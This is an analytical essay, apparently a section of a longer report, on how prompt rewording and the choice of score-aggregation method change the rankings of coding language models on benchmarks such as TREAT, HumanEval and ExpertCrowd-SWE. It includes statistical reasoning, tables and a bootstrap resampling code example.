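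Rewording a prompt can reverse the order of two models by a wide margin. In a task where models wrote tests for a given path, Pan and colleagues changed "Your test method should begin with" to "Initiate your test method with". CodeLlama 13B fell from 78% to 46% and Mistral 7B rose from 50% to 55%, so CodeLlama's 28-point lead became a nine-point deficit. Sampling is an unlikely cause because both models ran at temperature 0. But Pan and colleagues chose this example for its size, and the W of 0.92 on the same task means that few templates can have changed the ranking this much.

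### Whether the published template was unusual

To see how well the original template represents the rest, Pan and colleagues calculated a Z-score for each of the 80 model-task pairs. The Z-score is the distance between the original template's score and the average over all 100 templates, divided by the standard deviation across templates. It exceeded 1 in 24% of the pairs, which they describe as substantial variation.

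About 32% of the values in a normal distribution are more than one standard deviation from the mean. If the original templates had been chosen at random from their sets, about 25 of the 80 combinations would be that far from the mean, but only 19 were. The original templates were, if anything, slightly more typical than a random choice.

The Z-score also can't show how sensitive a model is to wording. A model whose scores range from 50% to 70% across templates can have the same Z-score as one whose scores range from 59% to 61%, because the calculation divides by the spread. Pan and colleagues found no clear pattern between Z-scores and average performance, and concluded that capability alone doesn't predict sensitivity. That may be true, but Z-scores can't support the conclusion, and the comparison should have used the standard deviations instead.

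### Gains from the best of 100 templates

Their other measure is the largest improvement any of the 99 new templates gave over the original, as a percentage of the original score. It exceeded 10% in 39% of the combinations. Luck inflates the best of 100 scores, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are normally distributed.

In defect detection, a model that guessed at random on 100 items would average 50%, with a standard deviation of five points between templates. Its best score would be about 62.5%, which is 25% higher than an original score of 50%. The ten models' largest gains on this task averaged 29%, so guessing could account for most of the apparent benefit from better wording. The models ran at a low temperature, so each would probably have repeated its answers if given the same template twice, but a model that can't recognise defects may still change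 its answers haphazardly when the template changes.

Relative percentages also make small changes in low scores look large. One listed example is a 10% relative gain for Mistral 7B on tests from a bug report, where the score rose from 16% to 18% after "ISSUE-ID" was changed to "ISSUE-id" in the prompt.

Chance doesn't explain all of the gains. On the four tasks from the TestEval benchmark, where the models ran at temperature 0, the best templates raised the scores of Mistral 7B and CodeGemma 7B by 36% to 166% relative to the original template. For tests of a whole program, Mistral's score rose from 32% to about 77%. Its average over all the templates was almost exactly its original score, so few templates can have helped this much. The original template may have led to many unusable replies that the best one avoided, and counting such replies would show whether it did. For the other eight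 models, the best template raised the score by more than 10% in only five of the 32 combinations of model and task.

Defect detection and these two models on TestEval account for more than half of the gains above 10%. On input and output prediction, which had 800 items and ten answers per item, only three of the 20 gains were above 10%, and the largest was 12.8%.

### Whether models share their best templates

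The prompt templates that work best differ between models, so a template chosen for one model may not suit another. Pan and colleagues compared the best templates for each pair of models by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. For the top 20 templates, this ratio averaged between 0.11 and 0.21 across all pairs, depending on the task.

The maximum value is 1, and chance alone would give about 0.11, because two random sets of 20 templates out of 100 share, on average, four of their 36 distinct templates. The real sets shared between four and seven. Knowing which templates suit one model therefore helps a little in choosing templates for another on some tasks, but not at all on defect detection or tests for a whole program.

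The low overlap between models' top 20 templates could have two causes. Models may respond differently to the same wording, which is the model-by-prompt effect that changes rankings. Or the top 20 templates may be hardly better than the rest, so that small random differences decide which ones make the list. Testing each model twice with the same 100 templates would help separate these explanations. If a model's own top 20 changed a great deal between runs, low overlap between models would be weak evidence that they respond differently to wording.

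### Wording compared with temperature

For output prediction, Pan and colleagues did five runs at each of five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0, and calculated an F ratio for each model. This ratio compares the variation between templates with the variation between repeated runs, and is about 1 if the templates make no difference. It was 56 for the least affected model and 6,888 for the most affected, so variation between runs can't account for the differences between templates.

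An F ratio doesn't directly measure the size of an effect, because it grows with the number of runs. If the experiment used all 100 templates, each template's average comes from 25 runs. An F ratio of 56 then means that the standard deviation between templates is √(55/25), or about 1.5 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Repeated runs vary little when each contains ten answers to 800 problems, so the effect could be less than a few points.

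The F ratio was larger for temperature than for templates in all ten models, and more than a hundred times as large in six. Pan and colleagues conclude that temperature matters more. But each temperature's average comes from 500 runs, which makes its F ratio about 20 times as large as a template's for an effect of the same size. When this difference is removed, the averages varied more between templates than between temperatures for CodeGemma, CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder, and less for the other seven models.

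The effect of wording was similar at every temperature. This experiment is the study's best evidence that rewording changes a model's score, but it doesn't show how often those changes reverse the order of two models.

### A small test of commercial and reasoning models

Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each model received ten prompt templates per task, nine of them new. The new templates were mostly those that had changed the open models' scores the most, so they were a harder test than a random sample would have been.

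The Z-score exceeded 1 in eight of 24 combinations (33%), again the rate expected by chance. The best template improved the original score by at most 4.2%, except on defect detection and writing tests from a bug report. Kendall's W was 1.00 on two tasks, 0.91 on one, between 0.49 and 0.76 on four, and 0.21 on defect detection. With three models, a single swap in the ranking changes W a lot, so the middle values could come from two models with nearly equal scores trading places.

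### Three wordings and 26 models

TREAT used only three wordings per task, but it covered more kinds of work and newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For translation and for input and output prediction, TREAT reports that the vast majority of models kept the same rank across all three wordings and that none moved more than five places. Models moved much further on vulnerability detection, code review and test writing.

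The spacing of the scores goes a long way towards explaining this difference:

| Task | Lowest and highest average score | How crowded the middle is |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output prediction | 28.8% to 98.1% | 7 of 26 models between 50% and 70% |
| Translation | 49.6% to 97.9% | 14 of 26 between 80% and 90% |
| Test writing (lines covered) | 32.6% to 82.6% | 17 of 26 between 64% and 70% |
| Vulnerability detection | 45.8% to 69.5% | 16 of 26 between 50% and 60% |
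| Review | 26.9% to 31.7% | 24 of 26 between 29% and 32% |

With 200 functions, a model's vulnerability detection score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Sixteen models score between 50% and 60%, so a change of three points, or six functions, is enough to move one of them past about five others. Because the models answered at temperature 0.8, some of that movement would have occurred even if Gao and colleagues had used the same prompt three times.

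Their most striking example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ranked between third and eighteenth depending on the prompt. They don't say whether this happened on vulnerability detection or review, and the change in score would be much larger on detection. Judging by the average scores, third and eighteenth place are 8.8 points apart on vulnerability detection, or about 18 of the 200 functions. Sampling alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, although this is an extreme example from many models and tasks. On review, the same two places are only 1.3 points apart, less than a tenth of a grade on the five-point scale. A difference that small could be real, because each model wrote about 2,000 reviews per prompt, but it would hardly matter to anyone choosing a model.

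There are signs that the effect of rewording a prompt for vulnerability detection really does depend on the model. GPT-4.1 did much better with the first prompt than with the other two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with the first than with the second. This may be because rewording changes how readily a model calls code vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 93% of the vulnerable functions but flagged so many safe ones that its accuracy was only 54.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 12% and had an accuracy of 51.7%. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could greatly change its behaviour without making it better at telling safe code from vulnerable code.

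The choice of score also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were less than three points apart in accuracy, but their F1 scores were 68% and 21%. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions that a model detects with the share of its warnings that are correct. If wording mainly changes how often a model warns, rankings by F1 will move more than rankings by accuracy.

Another version of the task, in which models see a vulnerable function together with the patched one, would be better for measuring the effect of wording. Models' scores on this version ranged from 9% to 91% of pairs labelled correctly. With differences this large, a small random change is much less likely to reorder the models.

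Even on input and output prediction, where rankings are more stable, a ranking from one prompt is poor evidence about which of the leading models is best. The top six models are within 1.7 points of each other, and a move of five places would take a model from first to sixth.

### Reworded problem descriptions

Akli and colleagues changed the description of each problem instead of the template, and tested ten models on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Of their three kinds of change, vaguer wording is closest to a paraphrase, although it also makes function and argument names less informative.

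On HumanEval, the vaguer wording lowered scores by between 1.3 and 12.2 points. Despite these unequal losses, the order of the models hardly changed. In rankings recalculated from the scores that Akli and colleagues report for both benchmarks and all three kinds of change, only models that had started within 1.4 points of each other switched places. For example, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder began 0.6 points behind the 6.7-billion-parameter version on HumanEval and finished 7.9 points ahead with the vaguer wording.

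The ranking was stable largely because the models' original scores were far apart, ranging from 37% to 96% on HumanEval and from 7% to 53% on LiveCodeBench. Ten models within a few points of each other would probably have changed places many times if their scores had dropped by the same amounts.

The new function names caused some of those losses. Akli and colleagues reran HumanEval with the reworded descriptions but the original function names, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3%, compared with 95.7% on the original prompts and 89.0% when the names changed as well. Either the new names made the model less accurate, or the tests for some problems still called the old names. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.3% on the original prompts to 90.9% with the reworded descriptions and original names, even though it had written those descriptions. It went from leading Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.6 points to trailing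 it by 5.4 points, or nine problems.

With the vaguer wording on LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 52 problems that it had failed before and failed 64 that it had solved. The result changed on 11% of the 1,055 problems, but the score fell by only 1.2 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Akli and colleagues ran each version once, and a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, so rewording may not have caused all of these changes.

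On HumanEval, the size of an edit to the prompt showed no relationship to the drop in performance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a paraphrase is harmless because it changes only a few words.

### Rewriting GitHub issues for agents

These coding experiments all use a single prompt and a single reply, whereas an agent on SWE-bench starts from a GitHub issue and then gathers more information. The results may therefore not apply to agents, which could plausibly be either more or less sensitive to rewording.

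An agent can inspect the code and run it, which may make up for an awkward sentence in the issue. LiveCodeBench offers similar protection because its examples and limits repeat much of the description. But small differences early in a run can grow. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a change in one generated word led an agent to use different search commands and reach a different outcome. A reworded issue could have the same effect.

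An agent also receives at least two texts that can be reworded, the system prompt and the issue. The system prompt is like a template because it affects every issue, while the issues are like separate problem descriptions. A benchmark's ranking could therefore be stable when the issues are reworded but not when the system prompt is.

A fair test of rewording would keep the error messages, file names and steps for reproducing the bug, because removing them makes the task harder. It would also run the original issues several times, because an agent's score can change by several points between identical runs. It would then check whether rewording changes the gap between two agents by more than repeated runs do.

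### Why two general studies seem to disagree

Two studies of general knowledge and reasoning appear to disagree about how much prompt changes affect rankings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change to the prompts altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the rankings of 34 models stayed largely the same. On every benchmark, Kendall's tau between the ranking on the original questions and a typical ranking on paraphrased ones was above 0.9.

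Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured stability. The 63% figure counts any change in order, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of the 561 pairs are in the opposite order. The rankings that Lunardi and colleagues describe as largely preserved would also count as changed by the measure behind the 63% figure, unless tau was exactly 1.

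The two studies also changed the prompts differently. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, so many of the effects cancelled out across thousands of questions. Romanou and colleagues' changes included typing errors, split words and extra characters around the prompt. Adding the same quotation marks or line breaks to every prompt can affect all the answers in a similar way, and these changes disturbed the rankings most. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. With worked examples, the correlations were higher, at 0.73 and 0.95 to 0.96 respectively.

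Paraphrasing had little effect on most models' scores. The table gives the average drop in score across six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the worst version of each kind of change. For paraphrasing, that is the worst of three rewordings.

| Model | Errors and changes within words | Characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
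| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The 63% figure combines all these kinds of change, so it reflects typing errors and stray punctuation more than paraphrasing. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may make questions more uniform and therefore easier, so people's own rewordings could have a larger effect.

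For most of the open models, roughly half of the variation in correct and wrong answers occurred between different prompts for the same question. For the commercial models, the share was more than a quarter. These shares include prediction noise, because each prompt was run only once. They also count changes on individual questions, many of which cancel out in the average, so they don't mean that wording determines half of a model's score or rank.

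The spacing of the models matters in both studies. Average scores in the study by Lunardi and colleagues ranged from 24% to 87%. A paraphrase that costs one model three points more than another can't reverse a lead of 30 points. To see how quickly the risk falls, suppose the gap between two models varies from one wording to the next with a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier invented example. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and there is no other noise, the chance that a single wording reverses the average order is:

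| Average gap between the models | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% |
| 3 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 5% |
| 10 points | Less than 0.1% |

If ten models were spaced five points apart, about one neighbouring pair would swap places for every two wordings. If they were one point apart, each wording would swap about three of the nine neighbouring pairs. The ranking would therefore look stable in the first case and unstable in the second, even if the models were equally sensitive to wording in both.

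### What is known about newer models

Much of the detailed evidence on coding comes from superseded models. Pan and colleagues ranked ten open models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest models in TREAT and in the study by Akli and colleagues are from 2025. *Brittlebench* appeared in October 2026, but the newest model in its main results is Claude Opus 4.5, and its ranking results cover only Llama and Qwen models. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models in ExpertCrowd-SWE.

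Stronger models can still be sensitive to wording. Paraphrasing the prompts lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to normal use. However, letting a model reason may not help much. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on prompts with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces, its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

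In TREAT, Gao and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output after changing its text, for example by renaming variables or adding misleading comments, without changing what the program did. The average change was zero for GPT-5 and a 1% loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered without extended reasoning, lost 21% and 28%. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-235B lost 28% when the comments were misleading. The results suggest that some reasoning models are much less easily distracted by the text around a problem, although the test altered programs rather than paraphrasing prompts.

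The strongest models may also look stable because the test was too easy. GPT-5 solved 99.5% of the unchanged output prediction problems, and a model that reliable is unlikely to change its answers when the wording changes. Rewording could matter more on harder problems that it solves only some of the time. Akli and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. With the vaguer wording, GPT-5-mini did worse on HumanEval, where it had solved 96% of the problems, but not on LiveCodeBench, where it had solved 53%. The amount of repeated information in the prompt may matter more than the difficulty of the problem.

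Even if current models are less sensitive to rewording than older ones, they could still change places often because the gaps between the leaders are small. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. If that were the true average gap, with a standard deviation of three points across prompts, GPT-6 Astra would lead on about one prompt in nine. With a standard deviation of one point, it would almost never lead. The published experiments don't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth for current models on coding tasks.

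## Combining several tasks into one ranking

Many leaderboards merge results from several tasks into one ranking. The order then depends on how the evaluator combines the results, as well as on the problems and prompts.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes about scales | What it does with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average the percentages | A point is worth the same on every task | Averages the errors, so an interval is easy to calculate |
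| Mean rank | Rank the models on each task and average the ranks | A place is worth the same on every task | Ignores it, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as a full place |
| Win rate | Count how often a model beats another model on a task | As for mean rank | As for mean rank |
| Standardised score | Express each score as standard deviations above or below the task's average, then average | A standard deviation between models is worth the same on every task | Stretches a task to full weight even if its differences are mostly noise |
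| Latent ability | Fit one ability per model and a difficulty per task | One ability explains the scores on all tasks | Can give noisy tasks less weight and produce an interval |

Win rate and mean rank give the same order if every model has a score on every task. With 26 models, a mean rank of 4.86 corresponds to a win rate of (26 − 4.86)/25, or 85%.

Averaging scores avoids turning tiny gaps into whole places in the ranking, but it gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to benchmarks, warns that a system can have the highest average because of a few outlying tasks. In TREAT, the standard deviation between models is 24 points on input and output prediction, 13 on generation and about 1 on review. A ranking by mean score therefore depends mostly on prediction and hardly at all on review.

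### TREAT's table in four orders

Gao and colleagues order their 26 models by mean rank. GPT-5 comes first on generation, summarisation, translation and test writing, second on input and output prediction and on vulnerability detection, and last on review. Its mean rank is 4.9, or 1.3 without review.

Fourth and 22nd place are only 1.6 points apart on review but 23.3 points apart on generation. Mean rank treats these gaps as equal.

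The next table shows the order recalculated from the published scores, with each model's place among the 26 in brackets. In the last column, a gap of less than five points counts as a tie, and tied models share the places between them. The five-point threshold is arbitrary. An evaluator should decide in advance what gap is too small to matter.

| Model | Mean rank | Mean score | Standardised score | Mean rank with near-ties |
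|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9 (1) | 80.1% (1) | 1.01 (tied 1) | 3.8 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.3 (2) | 74.2% (2) | 1.01 (tied 1) | 6.9 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.9 (3) | 71.1% (5) | 0.52 (3) | 10.5 (6) |
| o3-mini | 9.3 (4) | 71.5% (4) | 0.43 (5) | 11.3 (9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.0 (5) | 66.9% (12) | 0.40 (6) | 9.8 (tied 3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.1 (6) | 70.4% (6) | 0.48 (4) | 10.6 (7) |
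| o4-mini | 10.7 (7) | 72.0% (3) | 0.34 (7) | 9.8 (tied 3) |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 take the first two places in every ranking, but the order below them changes a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops to twelfth by mean score because it scored only 57.6% on input and output prediction, compared with 98.1% for o4-mini. Without that task, its mean score would be slightly higher than o4-mini's.

Standardising the scores removes GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's review score is only 3.4 points below average, but that is three standard deviations, which is enough to offset its large leads on other tasks.

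o3-mini falls to ninth when near-ties count as ties, because its good places on review and test writing rested on small gaps. On test writing it came seventh, at the top of a group of 17 models within five points of one another. The cut-off has its own drawback, since a gap of 4.9 points is a tie and one of 5.0 is a full loss. With results for individual problems, an evaluator could replace it with a paired test for each pair of models.

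### How a third model can reorder two others

Under mean rank, the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. B's developer then adds two smaller versions, B-mini and B-nano. On every task, B-mini is slightly worse than B, and B-nano is slightly worse than B-mini.

| Models in the table | A's ranks | B's ranks | A's mean | B's mean |
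|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| A, B, B-mini | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A, B, B-mini, B-nano | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Neither A nor B has changed, but B is now ahead. The smaller versions rank below both models on the first two tasks, but on the third they rank between B and A, which pushes A down.

TREAT's table has the same weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just ahead of Qwen3-235B, with a mean rank of 10.0 against 10.1. If GPT-4o, which is below both, were removed, Qwen3-235B would lead with a mean rank of 9.7 against 9.9.

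HELM, a broad benchmark of language tasks, ranks models by win rate. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that HELM's top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, switched places depending on whether the table included a smaller Cohere model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common because developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths.

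When tasks are combined using standardised scores, adding a model can change how the existing models rank against each other, because it changes each task's average and spread. Ranking by mean score avoids this, since each model's mean depends only on its own results.

Another way to avoid it is to compare each pair of models separately and rank whichever wins on more tasks above the other. But these results can form a cycle. In TREAT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats o4-mini on four of the seven tasks, o4-mini beats Qwen3-235B on four, and Qwen3-235B beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four. Two of these results depend on gaps of less than a point, so the cycle may be due to noise.

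Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting, explains why no rule based on rankings avoids all these problems. With at least three models, no rule can meet all of the following conditions for every possible set of task rankings:

- It produces a complete order without cycles.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
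- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but those from real benchmarks may be more regular. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such regularity in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, ranking models by measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output. One pattern that rules out cycles occurs when the models can be arranged on a single line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from its own best point. This held for all 57 subjects in 41% of the combinations of models and measures that they tried. They combined measures rather than coding tasks, so an evaluator combining coding tasks should check for cycles directly.

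### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much a benchmark's overall ranking can change while the models' order on each task stays the same. They defined diversity as 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between the task rankings.

One study tested benchmarks that average scores by replacing some of the answers in the answer key with random ones. On yes-or-no questions, replacing half the answers turns scores of 90% and 70% into 70% and 60%. The order stays the same but the gap halves, so the task has less influence on the average. The study then searched for the mixture of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most.

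The correlation between the diversity of a task set and the resulting disturbance to the ranking was 0.96. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, the model that moved furthest shifted by a third of the length of the ranking. The largest shift was 86% of the ranking's length on OpenLLM, a more varied set with a diversity of 0.82.

For the 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the experiment started with the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. One of these benchmarks was BigCode, which has three coding tasks. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, but on more than half of the benchmarks at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

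These are worst cases, found by searching for the most disruptive change, so ordinary leaderboard updates should affect the ranking less. They also don't justify dropping tasks that rank the models differently. A benchmark made of seven copies of one task would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it would measure only that task.

In TREAT, W across the seven tasks is 0.34, so its diversity is 0.66. Removing the review task lowers diversity to 0.52. Part of the original diversity therefore comes from a task on which the models barely differ, and disagreement of that kind makes a ranking unstable while providing little information about the models' strengths.

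### From a reworded prompt to the overall rank

Uncertainty on one task carries over into the combined result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank on one TREAT task varied by 15 places depending on the prompt, which is enough to change a mean rank over seven tasks by 2.1. The mean ranks of the fifth and twelfth models in the overall table also differ by 2.1.

Averaging over tasks reduces the effect of wording only if the effects are independent across tasks. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of three points across wordings on each of seven tasks. If the effects are independent, the average gap has a standard deviation of 3/√7, or about 1.1 points. If all seven templates share an instruction that affects the gap in the same way on every task, the standard deviation of the average is still three points.

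To carry all of this through to the final ranking, an evaluator can resample problems and prompts together:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement. If the tasks share problems, use the same draw for every task.
2. For each task, draw prompts with replacement, using the same prompts for every model. If several tasks share a style of wording, draw that style once for all of them.
3. Recalculate the scores, the ranks on each task and the overall ranks.
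4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of each model's overall ranks.

In this code, `scores` has four dimensions: task, model, prompt and problem. It assumes that the tasks share problems but have separately written prompts.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import rankdata

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
T, M, P, N = scores.shape
ranks = np.empty((10_000, M))

for k in range(10_000):
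    problems = rng.integers(0, N, N)
    task_scores = np.empty((T, M))
    for t in range(T):
        prompts = rng.integers(0, P, P)
        sample = scores[t][:, prompts][:, :, problems]
        task_scores[t] = sample.mean(axis=(1, 2))
    mean_rank = rankdata(-task_scores, axis=1).mean(axis=0)
    ranks[k] = rankdata(mean_rank)

low, high = np.percentile(ranks, [2.5, 97.5], axis=0)
```

If each task has its own problems, the line of code that draws them belongs inside the inner loop. When tasks share problems, drawing them separately for each task usually makes the interval too narrow. For example, if the gap between two models has a standard error of three points on each of two tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 2.1 points if the errors are independent, but 2.6 if their correlation is 0.5.

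With only three prompts per task, resampling captures about two thirds of the prompt variance, so these intervals are also too narrow. Two models' rank intervals can overlap even if one nearly always ranks above the other, because both ranks may move up and down together across resamples. Reporting how often each model finished above the models ranked closest to it is therefore also useful.

The procedure treats the choice of tasks as fixed, which is right for a company that cares about exactly those tasks. A claim about coding in general is less certain, because other tasks might have given a different result. GPT-5's mean score in TREAT is 6.0 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. If the seven tasks were a random sample of coding tasks, the 95% interval for that lead would run from −0.8 to 12.7 points.

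### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages and ranks are hard to use when models have been tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but a model doesn't need a score on all of them. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks can be used to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others.

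The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, adds a slope to the Rasch model that PromptEval uses:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

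A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. If all models score alike on a benchmark, their scores provide little information about capability. TREAT's review task would probably count for very little in such an index.

The scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It reports a 90% interval for every other model relative to these two. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks at once, adding results for other models can slightly change a model's score.

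The formula assumes that one general capability explains most of the differences between models. In support of this, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. Like the correlations between LiveCodeBench's tasks, these are probably high partly because they cover a wide range of models. They don't show that the leading models rank in the same order on every task.

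If one model is better at repair and another at generation, the formula treats the difference as noise around each model's general capability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a software ECI of 160 does as well on software benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The intervals for these indexes account for the choice of benchmarks by resampling each model's results. The software index still combines different kinds of coding work, so it can't show whether a model is better at writing tests or fixing bugs.

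*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fits a simpler statistical model without slopes, and its ranking broadly agrees with the ECI. It keeps only the best scaffold for each model on each benchmark, which favours models that people have tried in more scaffolds.

### One number or a profile

The argument for a single number is that someone choosing a model has to pick one, and a table of seven scores leaves them to decide how much each score matters. Some research also needs one value per model. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates how the price of AI services has changed after allowing for quality, which requires a quality measure covering models from different years. It handles uncertainty in the capability values well, by recalculating the price index for many plausible sets of them.

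Others argue that an honest summary must give a separate result for each task. Perlitz and colleagues advise keeping scores for distinct abilities separate where possible. Shibaev and colleagues found that large gains on SWE-bench did not carry over to their Django tasks, and they object to treating a few benchmarks as evidence of general coding capability. They recommend broad assessment for leading models, suites of several tasks for research on smaller ones, and user studies for narrow applications.

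A single number is reasonable when the models rank in mostly the same order on each task, when their scores are far apart, or when the person using it knows how much each task matters. A profile that lists each task's score separately is better when readers have different needs, or when developers may have trained a model for one of the tasks. Developers of coding models usually have an incentive to train for particular tasks, and the leading models' scores are close together, so a public comparison should at least include the profile.

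A profile of scores across tasks can sometimes settle which model is best. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses rankings that can leave some pairs unordered. In a strict version, one model ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every task. By that rule, GPT-5 ranks above no other model in TREAT, because it came last on review. But if gaps of less than five points don't count, no model beats GPT-5 on any task, and GPT-5 beats every other model on at least one. It is then the best choice whatever weight each task gets.

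When the tasks rank the models differently, a company can combine the scores into one number by converting them to a common unit, such as programmer time. Suppose it needs 100 programs written and 50 translated each month, and a failure takes 20 minutes of a programmer's time in writing and an hour in translation. At TREAT's success rates, failures would take up about 10 hours a month with o3-mini and 16 with Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude Sonnet 4 ranks higher in the overall table. The company can vary these times and the success rates within plausible ranges to see whether its choice would change.
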